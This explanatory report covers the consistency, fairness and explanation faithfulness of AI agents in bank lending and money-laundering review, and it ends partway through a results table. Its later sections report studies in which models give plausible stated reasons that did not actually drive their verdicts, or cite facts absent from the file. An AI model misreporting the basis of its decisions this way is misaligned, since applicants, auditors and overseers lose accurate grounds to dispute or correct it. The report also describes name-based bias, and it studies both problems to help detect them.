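Hosted commercial models were more consistent than the small model without fixed settings. Claude Haiku 4.5, at temperature zero, gave the most common verdict for the case in 319 of 320 runs, and Claude Opus 5, on its default settings, did so in 959 of 960. In the one exception, Opus referred a loan application that was a clear approval, citing a single delinquency on the applicant's record. Han treats the two deviations as proof that hosted models can vary and declines to estimate a rate from them. The models ran without extended reasoning or live tools, so an agent that plans its own investigation would have more opportunities to vary.

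Banks may not be able to set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says Anthropic removed the setting with Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Opus 5 returned an error when Han tried to set it.

### When the model changes

In the first study, Han also ran the 32 cases three times each on four Claude Opus releases spanning 185 days. The second release's most common verdict matched the first's on every case. Agreement with the original verdicts then fell to 29 of 32 cases. Every changed verdict was more cautious, for example "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases changed verdicts on different cases, so a bank could not have used one update to predict which decisions the next would alter.

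The new verdicts may have been better, but a bank needs the old model to rerun an old decision, and providers retire models. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists a launch date of 16 April 2026 and an end of life no sooner than 16 April 2027. The model that recommended the bakery's three-year loan could easily be retired before the loan ends.

Conventional credit models have the same problem, as Han's third study shows without using a language model. The study fitted two logistic regressions to real applications for home-equity credit lines, using the same five variables. The first version was fitted to 5,808 records and the second, a routine refresh, to 7,745. On 1,937 applications not used to fit either model, the two ranked risk equally well, each with a 79.0% chance of scoring a bad risk higher than a good one.

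But 23 of the 1,937 applicants, or 1.2%, got a different decision. The policy approved applicants who scored below 0.45, referred those from 0.45 up to 0.55 and refused the rest. One applicant's score moved from 0.5580 to 0.5488, which changed a refusal into a referral. All 23 had original scores within about 0.016 of a cut-off. Han tried 39 pairs of cut-offs and each produced at least 14 changes, so the choice of cut-offs did not explain the result. Each version gave an applicant the same score and decision every time it ran, so rerunning the current model would not have revealed the difference.

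### Adding agents

Han's second study varied how the agents were arranged. In the multi-agent versions, three agents read the case and extracted facts, market conditions and policy rules. Later agents saw only reports from earlier ones, and a final agent gave the verdict. At temperature zero, the one-agent and ten-agent versions of Llama 3.2 3B each repeated all of its own verdicts, but the two versions agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Both used the same model, cases and bank instructions, so the arrangement changed half of the decisions.

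The fourth study repeated the experiment on 32 real applications from the credit data. The earlier statistical model had refused 12, referred 10 and approved 10, an almost even spread with a differentiation score of 0.997. Han excluded the 23 applicants whose decisions had changed between versions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B over five runs per case, with no temperature set. The last column counts the most common verdicts on the real applications.

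| Agents | Agreement, invented cases | Differentiation, invented cases | Agreement, real loans | Differentiation, real loans | Verdicts, real loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.912 | 0.324 | 0.863 | 0.000 | 32 approve |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.336 | 0.656 | 0.629 | 17 refuse, 15 refer |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.367 | 0.619 | 0.615 | 19 refuse, 13 refer |
| 20 | 0.869 | 0.264 | 0.725 | 0.343 | 28 refuse, 4 refer |
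| 30 | 0.800 | 0.286 | 0.763 | 0.439 | 26 refuse, 6 refer |
| 40 | 0.875 | 0.086 | 0.763 | 0.343 | 28 refuse, 4 refer |
| 50 | 0.850 | 0.086 | 0.744 | 0.213 | 30 refuse, 2 refer |

On the invented cases, agreement fell when Han went from one agent to five and had mostly recovered by forty. By then, however, the system had almost stopped distinguishing between cases. It escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, while the single agent had cleared some and escalated others. A bank that tracked only agreement might mistake this for reliability, but a system that escalates every alert saves investigators no work and doesn't help them identify suspicious customers.

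On the real loans, one Llama 3.2 3B agent ran at temperature zero, and its output for each application was identical in all five runs, so agreement was 1.000. It approved all 32 applicants, including the 12 whom the statistical model had refused. With fifty agents and no temperature set, Llama refused 30 of the 32.

Han attributes the uniform verdicts to the summaries, each of which can drop a detail that distinguishes one case from another. No later agent can recover that detail without access to the file. A theorem of information theory implies that the final verdict cannot contain more information about the case than the first layer of reports does, but it does not show that lost information caused the uniform verdicts. Adding agents also added model calls and text, and some agents had instructions to look for risks or objections, which may have pushed the system towards caution. On the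 real loans, the single agent was already useless, and the system distinguished between cases better with a moderate number of agents, then less well with a larger number.

Using a larger model did not clearly avoid the problem. With one agent, Llama 3.1 8B approved 31 of the 32 real applicants. With ten agents it referred 31 of them, and with fifty it referred 30. On the invented cases, Claude Sonnet 5 started with a much higher differentiation score, 0.749, but the score fell by 68% with forty agents.

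These studies are better at showing what can go wrong than how often it does. With only 32 cases, a single changed verdict moves the share by three percentage points. Differentiation is even less stable, and using three runs instead of five changed one of Llama 3.1 8B's scores from 0.214 to 0.414. Most of the multi-agent tests used small models because commercial ones did not offer the necessary settings. A bank is also unlikely to use a chain of forty agents to review a loan, so the disagreement between one agent and ten is more relevant in practice.

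### Drift in other financial tasks

Some research on "output drift", meaning changes in a model's output when the input stays the same, treats identical wording as the goal. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on questions about banks' annual reports, client summaries and database queries, with 16 runs under each condition. At temperature zero, two small models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, gave identical output every time. On the annual-report questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave identical output in 75% of runs and Mistral Medium in 56%. The rate for GPT-OSS-120B was 12.5% on all three tasks.

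Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work, and they class the largest model as non-compliant, which is a stronger rule than the evidence supports. Their main measure counts a different word order as a failure even if the decision is the same. They also acknowledge that they measured repeatability and not correctness, so Han's small model would have passed even though it approved every applicant, because it did so in identical words.

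Khatchadourian's later paper, *Replayable Financial Agents*, compares agents' decisions across repeated runs. The agents examined 50 invented compliance alerts and chose to dismiss, investigate or escalate each one. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 82% of the alerts, Claude Opus 4 on 72% and Gemini Flash on 68%. Qwen2.5-7B did so on all 50 alerts over eight runs. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the software recorded "investigate" whenever it could not find a valid decision in a model's output.

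*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) removed that flaw and tested newer models. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 50 compliance alerts and 50 problems with financial data three times. Of the 600 runs, 570 produced records complete enough to compare.

| Agreement on | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools used, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
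| Tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The lowest possible score with three runs is 33%, so the full sequence of lookups varied a great deal. Some of the variation was trivial, such as a differently worded reason for escalating, but some affected the evidence the agent found. In one data problem, Sonnet searched the history of earlier repairs with slightly different terms. One search found nothing, while the other two returned a record of 50 similar cases. All three runs ended in escalation, so comparing only the decisions would have missed the difference.

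Prescribing an agent's steps appears to make it more consistent. In a separate test of account reconciliation, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 had to make the same four lookups in every case. Over eight runs, both repeated their lookups, decisions and final text exactly on all the cases that Khatchadourian could score. The task was also simpler, so the fixed steps may not fully explain the consistency.

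*DFAH-Bench* also compares consistency with correctness. Khatchadourian wrote 108 situations in which a banking assistant proposes an action, and written rules determine whether to allow it, block it or send it for review. Two AI judges assessed each situation three times. Jev, a commercial system that picks from fixed categories, averaged 98.7% agreement across its repeated answers but matched the rules only 54.5% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was less consistent, at 93.1%, but matched the rules 82.6% of the time. Jev gave the same wrong answer all three times in 46 situations, compared with nine for DeepSeek. In a further test of a referral offer with an expiry date, Jev allowed the action in all 40 requests that omitted the current date, although the date was needed to determine whether the offer was still open.

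The format of the input also affected decisions. Khatchadourian renamed the labels on tool calls and reformatted the data without changing its meaning. These changes altered Jev's decisions 10 percentage points more often than DeepSeek's, after subtracting ordinary variation between runs. A bank can therefore change some verdicts by updating the software that prepares the files.

For important decisions, Khatchadourian and Franco suggest requiring several runs to agree. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and each run independently gives the more common one with probability 0.9. A majority of five runs will then give that verdict 99% of the time. If the probability is only 0.55, as it might be for a bakery whose approval depends on one flood invoice, the majority will give it 59% of the time. Voting therefore helps less on borderline files, and it cannot correct an error that every run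 makes.

### How consistent are people?

Human reviewers also give different answers to the same case, and the answers often differ by more than managers expect. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a colleague measured this at an insurance company in what they called a noise audit. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes how about 50 underwriters priced realistic cases of insuring financial firms against fraud. For any two underwriters, they calculated the difference between the prices as a percentage of the average of the two. Prices of $7,250 and $12,750, for example, would differ by 5,500 / 10,000, or 55%.

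That was the median difference among the underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Among claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%. When Kahneman and two co-authors asked 828 executives from various industries how much they expected expert judgments to vary, the median answer was 10%.

Loan officers' judgments depend on how the bank pays them. In experiments by Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012), commercial bank loan officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive incentive schemes than under pay-for-performance. This shift is systematic rather than random, but it still means that an applicant's assessment depends on something other than the file.

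The insurer's 55% and an agent's 95% measure different things, so they don't show that agents are far more consistent than people. The first measures differences in price between people, and the second measures how often one system repeats a choice among three options. Rerunning an agent is more like showing one underwriter the same file again. People vary in that situation too, as Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly, but the insurer's figure does not measure that variation. Han's comparison of two differently arranged systems, which disagreed on half of the cases, is closer to the noise audit. None of these studies gave the same files to both people and agents.

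Fifty underwriters with different habits will make different mistakes, some of which will partly cancel out across a loan book. The stable false beliefs in *MortarBench* suggest that a single agent repeats the same mistake on every similar file. The bank can correct such a mistake for all future applicants at once, but only after someone has compared the agent's verdicts with the right answers.

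## Do agents treat equivalent applicants alike?

The evidence differs by task. In a 2026 test of loan decisions, two models showed no consistent preference among names that suggest different races and sexes. But in *MortarBench*, the mortgage test described earlier, all seven models were much more likely to mark a deposit as possibly foreign if the sender's name was not English. If an agent repeats its mistakes on every similar file, this mistake would repeatedly affect applicants who receive money from people with non-English names.

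### Identical files, different names

A matched-applicant test gives a reviewer several copies of one file that differ only in a detail signalling the applicant's group, usually a name. For example, a tester could submit the bakery's loan file six times, changing only the owners' names. If the reviewer consistently treats some copies worse, the names must be the cause. Bertrand and Mullainathan made the method well known by testing employers with matched job applications. It works well on language models because each copy goes to the model separately, with no sign that it is being compared with others.

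However, a name carries several signals at once. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) asked four language models and ten people about the 30 first names in its test. Every rater identified the intended race of every name, but their impressions of social class followed race closely. Two of the models also judged people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 70% and 100% of their ratings, compared with at most 10% for Black and white names. An agent that gives an applicant with a Hispanic name a lower score may be responding to ethnicity, presumed poverty, presumed foreign birth or the name's unfamiliarity. The applicant is worse off in any case, but a bank needs to know the cause to fix the agent.

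The test also holds constant the facts that differ between groups in real life. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than five years. An agent applying that policy would pass a test that changes only applicants' names, even if the policy shut out most recent immigrants.

### Names on deposits

Toles and colleagues varied the name of a person who had sent the applicant money. They added a deposit labelled "ACH CREDIT" (ACH is a US network for bank transfers) followed by a name, and asked each model which deposits could be of foreign origin. They made ten names for each of six languages from the most common given names and surnames. The table shows how often each model listed the added deposit.

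| Model | English | Spanish and French | Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, original script | The same names in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 100% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 40% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30% | 65% | 100% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20% | 75% | 100% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
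| Average | 15.7% | 46.4% | 92.4% | 52.9% |

The average across the five other languages in their usual scripts was 74.0%, against 15.7% for English. The question was loosely worded, since almost any deposit could come from abroad. That could justify listing every deposit, but not listing Arabic names and leaving out English ones.

Much of the gap comes from the script the names were written in. Writing the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters brought their average down to about the level of Spanish and French names. The change helped least with Chinese names, 77% of which the models still listed. American bank statements usually print names in Latin letters, so the last column is probably closer to what a lender would see. GPT-5.5 listed none of the names in that column, so a model can do the task without this error.

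Company names produced a larger gap, averaging 64.9 percentage points. Kimi and DeepSeek, both built by Chinese companies, listed every deposit from a company with a Chinese name.

The researchers' confidence filter keeps only the items that the model rates 5 out of 5, a rating the prompt reserved for cases that need no assumptions. The filter helped here too, reducing the average gap for personal names from 58.3 to 33.1 points and eliminating GPT-5.5's. For company names, however, it widened the gap from 70 to 78 points for Claude and from 64 to 84 for Kimi. It removed every English company from their lists but left most of the others, so the two models were treating a foreign name as conclusive.

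In lending, a model may mark a deposit as foreign because it associates the sender's name with another country. The underwriter may then ask the applicant for more documents or leave the money out of the applicant's funds. This can happen whatever the applicant's own name is, since the sender may be a relative or customer.

The same error matters in onboarding, where links to other countries can raise a customer's risk rating. If the bakery supplies a café whose owner has an Arabic name, an agent might report nonexistent foreign income, and an analyst might then ask where the money comes from or turn the bakery away. Models can also make the opposite error, as the small model did when it missed most matches between names in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. An agent could therefore be too suspicious of ordinary customers with such names and still miss one who is on a sanctions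 list.

Toles and colleagues also varied the payment service in questions unrelated to foreign transactions. Replacing an American service such as Venmo with one used mainly elsewhere, such as M-Pesa, made little difference. The names of informal transfer systems such as *hawala*, which many low-income migrant workers use to send money, had a larger effect on some models. Gemini listed these payments 23 percentage points more often than those made through the non-US services, while Claude listed them 7 points less often, differences that would not have appeared in a test that changed only the applicant's name.

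### When noise looks like bias

*AgentFairBench* tests decisions directly. Morla and colleagues wrote invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and gave each profile six names, a male and a female name for each of three groups (white, Black and Hispanic). They collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Claude Fable and Llama 3.1 8B. In the lending task, the model approved or refused the loan and chose one of five interest-rate tiers.

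Because models vary from run to run, six names will get somewhat different answers by chance, and it is easy to underestimate how different. Suppose an agent approves a borderline loan 90% of the time, whatever the name. Two runs will disagree with probability

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

Six runs, one for each name, will fail to agree with probability

1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶ = 46.9%.

The names have no effect in this example. Disagreement is 2.6 times as common with six draws as with two because six draws have more chances to differ. A tester who compared the two figures might wrongly attribute the increase to changing the name.

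Scores behave the same way. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that a score is at most *x*, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of *k* scores is

∫ [1 − *F*(*x*)^*k* − (1 − *F*(*x*))^*k*] d*x*.

The expression in brackets is the probability that some of the scores fall at or below *x* and others above it. This probability grows with *k*, and so does the expected gap. For scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 1.128σ for two runs and 2.534σ for six, about 2.25 times as large.

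Morla and colleagues found this problem in an earlier draft of their own paper, which reported that the spread across six names was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs. They had read this as substantial bias, but nearly all of it came from comparing six results with two, which alone gives a factor of 2.25. The correct comparison is with the spread across six runs with the same name, which a tester can estimate by repeating identical files. Of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, 32 exceeded the old benchmark and only 10 exceeded the corrected one. In those ten, the model's output hardly varied, so the noise estimate was close to zero and the ratio meant little.

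A spread can also hide a small but consistent bias, so the researchers ran a second test. They averaged the scores for each group and measured the gap between the highest and lowest averages. Then they shuffled the group labels 10,000 times within each set of six and counted how often the gap was at least as large. If this happens rarely, the names probably affect the scores.

### What the loan decisions showed

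Neither test gave convincing evidence of bias in lending. Claude Haiku's spread in interest-rate tiers was 0.71 to 0.82 times what chance would produce, depending on the prompt. Llama's spread was 2.4 times what chance would produce under one prompt, but the uncertainty range was 1.2 to 13.8, and the shuffling test found no consistent order among the groups. Under every prompt, the group with the lowest approval rate was approved at least 85% as often as the group with the highest. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign.

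This is reasonable evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one, since the test used only 12 loan profiles. With three runs per file, the number used for most of Haiku's lending results, the test had a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 run-to-run standard deviations in one group's scores caused by the names, and a 48% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. With Llama's two runs per file, those chances fall to 77% and 33%.

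Haiku also approved too many applications for its results to reveal much about the effect of names. It approved 93.8% of the borderline applications and 35.7% of those the researchers had labelled clear refusals, which leaves little room for a name to turn an approval into a refusal. Llama approved 56.0% of the borderline applications and 11.7% of the clear refusals, so the lack of a pattern in its decisions is more informative.

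The larger Claude models have usable results only for hiring. Four of the 14 hiring combinations showed a consistent difference between groups, and in all four, white men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The effect is small, and with five names per group it may partly reflect the names chosen. Still, a bank that checked only whether its agent disadvantages minority applicants would have missed this difference.

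Each decision came from a single call to a model with no tools, despite the benchmark's name. The "agent" versions only added instructions, such as to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. A real agent first collects and labels the evidence, and the errors in *MortarBench* occur at that stage. Even if an agent weighs the finished file fairly, it could already have marked one applicant's deposits as foreign in an earlier step.

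In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier generation of models on real loan applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates.

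The lending results in *AgentFairBench* do not show that pattern, but they come from invented profiles and two small models, so they cannot show that the problem has gone. A bank should not rely on the instruction either. Morla and colleagues cite work on hiring by Karvonen and Marks, who found that such instructions suppressed bias in simple test cases but stopped working when the cases included realistic detail.

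A bank can run its own test cheaply. Morla and colleagues recommend running 36 profiles three times under each name, which takes 648 calls for six names. Their full set of 1,080 calls cost about $2.20 with Claude Haiku.

### Bias from a combination of agents

Testing each agent separately may not be enough to detect bias. Madigan and colleagues, cited by Morla and colleagues, simulated credit scoring by several agents and reported a bias that no single agent accounted for.

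Two agents can each refuse two groups at the same rate and still, together, refuse one group more often. Suppose a bank lends only if both a cash-flow agent and a document agent pass the applicant, and each agent refuses 10 out of every 100 applicants from each group. In group A, the applicants with weak finances are also the ones with missing documents, so both agents refuse the same ten people. In group B, the agents refuse different people, so the bank turns away 20% of group B but only 10% of group A. To find this gap, the bank has to compare the groups' final refusal rates as well as each agent's.

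### What US law now forbids

US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, which a matched-applicant test checks for directly. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that hurts one group more without sufficient justification, even if the lender doesn't intend it. The five-year address policy might have this effect.

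The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination in credit, including business credit, on grounds such as race, sex, religion and national origin. From 1977 its implementing rules, Regulation B, recognised an "effects test", which allowed claims of disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in a final rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The agency's new position, as summarised in its *12 CFR Part 1002*, is that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

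Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and so does designing or applying a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic in order to favour or harm a group. An agent that marks down applicants with Arabic names is hard to classify under these rules. It treats otherwise identical files differently, which resembles disparate treatment, but perhaps nobody at the bank intended it. A bank that learns of the pattern from its own tests and keeps using the agent would find it harder to claim it did not know.

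The National Fair Housing Alliance, a non-profit, and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims because it bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the Supreme Court relied on the same phrase when it accepted such claims in employment. The plaintiffs add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The CFPB says that the best reading of the text does not authorise disparate-impact claims, and that it therefore had no need to consider the law's purpose.

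The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the amended rule while the case continues, so lenders must follow it for now. Judge Beryl Howell set a deadline of 12 January 2027 for the last brief (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The losing side will probably appeal, and the case may reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

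The amendment applies only to ECOA. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, a separate statute covering mortgages and other loans secured by homes, permits disparate-impact claims. That act would generally apply to the bakery's loan only if the owners pledged a home as security.

State law may go further. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Fourteen state attorneys general announced on 17 September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A lender that operates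 in several states may therefore still have to answer for disparities it did not intend.

Regulation B governs credit, so it does not cover the bakery's application for an ordinary business account. If an agent wrongly reports foreign deposits, the error could breach Regulation B in the loan review, but ECOA would not apply to the same error in the account review.

The rule change may already be reducing testing. Two of the plaintiffs in the Washington case, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders look for discrimination in their credit models, and they told the court they had lost work as lenders adjusted to the new rule. Outsiders will also have less information, because on 1 May the CFPB dropped loan prices and reasons for refusal from the data it requires lenders to report on small-business loans.

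## Can the agent's stated reasons be relied on?

The agent's stated reasons can't be relied on without a test. An agent that refuses a loan can write a clear, plausible reason that had no effect on the refusal. This matters most in lending, where the law entitles applicants to the real reasons. In the studies so far, language models restated reasons accurately when another system supplied them, but did much worse when they had to work out the reasons themselves.

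### What an applicant is owed

Under ECOA and Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit, or changes its terms for the worse, must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or explain how to get them. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender using the standard checklist cannot tick the closest item if the real reason is not listed. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

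The CFPB applied these duties to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 said that lenders had to give reasons even if their model was too complex to understand. Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2024) gave the example of an algorithm that refuses an applicant because of their profession. Stating the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income.

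The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and the page for the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), now carries only an archive notice. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, including these two. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) described the step as "not necessarily final".

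A lender using an agent must still give specific and accurate reasons, but it can no longer cite the bureau's examples as current guidance. The circulars never bound lenders, and the wording they relied on comes from the statute, Regulation B and its commentary. The April 2026 amendment to Regulation B dealt with other subjects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists these as disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs.

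The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the explanation could show how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

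Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on most types of high-risk system, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. When lenders must comply depends on the Act's timetable for such systems. Both rights probably exclude the bakery because they concern the assessment of individuals, but they might cover its owners if the bank scored them personally.

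In onboarding, where ECOA does not apply, the reasons for escalating an alert go to investigators, auditors and supervisors. A false reason still does harm, because the next reviewer will check the wrong thing.

### Why a convincing reason can be false

A language model writes its verdict and its reasons in the same way, one token at a time. This process doesn't ensure that the reasons describe the computation behind the verdict. After writing "refuse", the model writes text that plausibly follows a refusal, and its training data contain plenty of stock reasons for refusing loans. Asking for the reasoning first can help, since the verdict may then depend on the written steps, but a detail the model never mentions can still affect the verdict.

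An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. A reason can be true of the file without being faithful. If an agent refuses the bakery and cites coverage of 1.22 against a minimum of 1.25, an underwriter can confirm both numbers. But the agent might have approved a florist with the same coverage, which would suggest that low coverage doesn't fully explain the refusal.

Sometimes an agent's stated reason has no basis in the file. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of mortgage decisions based on real applications, reports that a finance-adapted Llama model cited credit history and insufficient cash disproportionately often for some applicants, although the prompt contained no credit information. Llama models also cited collateral unevenly across applicants when the loan-to-value ratios were identical. Other models often gave the reason as "Other", which leaves an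 applicant nothing to correct or dispute. Instructions to avoid bias changed the pattern but did not remove it. With those instructions, a Qwen model gave applicants from minority neighbourhoods fewer specific reasons and cited "Other" more often.

Reading the model's step-by-step reasoning does not show whether its stated reasons are reliable either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models sometimes answered "yes" both to "Is X greater than Y?" and to the reverse question, and gave reasoning to support each answer. The paper also tested whether tools that inspect a model's internal state help predict its behaviour. On Qwen3-8B, no tool did better than reading the transcript alone.

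Researchers often test written reasoning by editing it and seeing whether the answer changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) argues that this overstates how much the answer depends on the reasoning, because damaged text can disturb the answer regardless of what the text meant. Its stricter test replaces the model's internal representation of one step with that of a different step, and counts a success only if the answer changes to the one the new step implies. The stronger of the two models tested did better, while the weaker one's stated reasoning stopped determining its answers as the tasks got harder.

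### Changing the fact in the reason

A bank can run a simpler test without access to the model's internals by changing one fact in the file and rerunning the case. Under the working definition in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), an explanation is faithful if it mentions the changed fact when the change altered the decision, and leaves it out when the change did not.

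The test needs a control, as an experiment outside finance shows. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose among possible answers to factual questions and say what was missing from the profile of an answer they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile.

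In about 380 cases with three models, 25 choices switched to the rejected candidate only after the sentence relevant to the stated reason was added, and 7 only after the irrelevant one was. The stated reason seems to have had some influence, but the difference is only about five percentage points, and three other models showed no clear effect. In a version with more candidates, the irrelevant sentence led to more switches when it was added to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. An edit to a sensitive part of the file can therefore change a verdict even when its content is irrelevant.

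Software that scores a model's responses can also make mistakes. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, an early version of Rastogi's scoring software recorded the model as choosing the option it had just rejected. Left uncorrected, that error would have produced six significant results instead of four.

In a hypothetical case, an applicant for a personal loan earns $5,000 a month and appears to owe $2,400 a month in debt payments, a debt ratio of 48%. The agent refuses the loan, and the only reason given in the letter is that the debt ratio is too high. The applicant replies that $600 of the payments belong to a car loan repaid last year. The correct ratio is 1,800 / 5,000, or 36%.

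The lender corrects the figure everywhere it appears, since a leftover $2,400 in a summary would contradict the corrected figure. It keeps everything else the same and runs the agent ten times, because a single run could differ by chance. The agent still refuses in nine of the ten runs, so the stated reason fails the test.

The failure has two possible explanations, and the lender can tell them apart by changing a second fact, the applicant's only five months in the job. The table shows how often two agents might refuse each version of the file.

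| Debt ratio | Time in job | First agent refuses | Second agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 5 months | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 36% | 5 months | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 48% | 3 years | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 36% | 3 years | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The first agent hardly responds to the debt ratio. It refused because of the applicant's short time in the job, so the letter citing the debt ratio is wrong. The second agent refuses if either fact is bad, so the debt ratio was a real reason, but the letter left out the short time in the job, which was enough on its own. In both cases, an applicant who corrects only the debt figure will be refused again. The lender should also make an irrelevant change to the file, such as a new phone number, to check that editing alone does not alter the verdict.

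With ten runs per version of the file, the test can distinguish 9 refusals from 1, but not 9 from 7. It also covers only the facts that someone thinks to change, and a full file contains hundreds.

### Building the check into alert review

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) includes this kind of test in a four-step process for sorting money-laundering alerts. The system recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating each alert.

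Suppose the bakery makes four cash deposits of $9,500 in a month, when the bank expected about $12,000 in total. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a launderer might split a large sum into deposits below that amount.

First, the system gathers a small bundle of evidence: the rule that raised the alert, the customer's profile, the transactions, the relevant policy and similar past cases. Each item gets an identifier. The search leaves out superseded policies and anything the reviewer isn't allowed to see.

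Second, the language model writes a verdict, a confidence level and a rationale. Every paragraph must cite at least one item in the bundle. The model must list the evidence for its verdict separately from the evidence against it and any missing evidence. For the bakery, the deposits and the policy on splitting might support escalation, a permit for a Christmas market stall might count against it, and the till records might be missing.

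Software checks that every cited item exists and that amounts and dates match the evidence. If either check fails, the software reports the specific error to the model, which tries again. This catches invented citations, but a model can still cite a genuine document that had no influence on its verdict.

The fourth step is meant to detect that. The model proposes small, realistic changes to the case that should reverse the verdict, and a separate set of rules or a simple scoring model judges whether they would. The system then runs the model on the altered case and checks whether its reasons change to match. Another version of the check removes a key piece of evidence and tests whether the model stops relying on it.

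For the bakery, the system could replace the four deposits with daily ones of different sizes that add up to the same $38,000. If the agent now recommends monitoring and drops the claim about splitting, the result supports its original reason. If it still escalates and still cites splitting, its recommendation doesn't depend on the deposit pattern it gave as its reason. If it escalates because $38,000 is three times the expected amount, the total may have been enough for it to escalate the original case too.

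Torres and colleagues evaluated the method mainly on SynthAML10, a set of 20,000 artificial alerts and over 16 million transactions modelled on confidential data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. They also used a simulator that inserts known laundering patterns. Where the data had dates, they used the earliest 70% of alerts for training and the latest 20% for testing. The first three columns cover alerts that the system escalated. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model responded properly when key evidence was removed.

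| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Valid citations | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | | |
| Boosted trees | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 | | |
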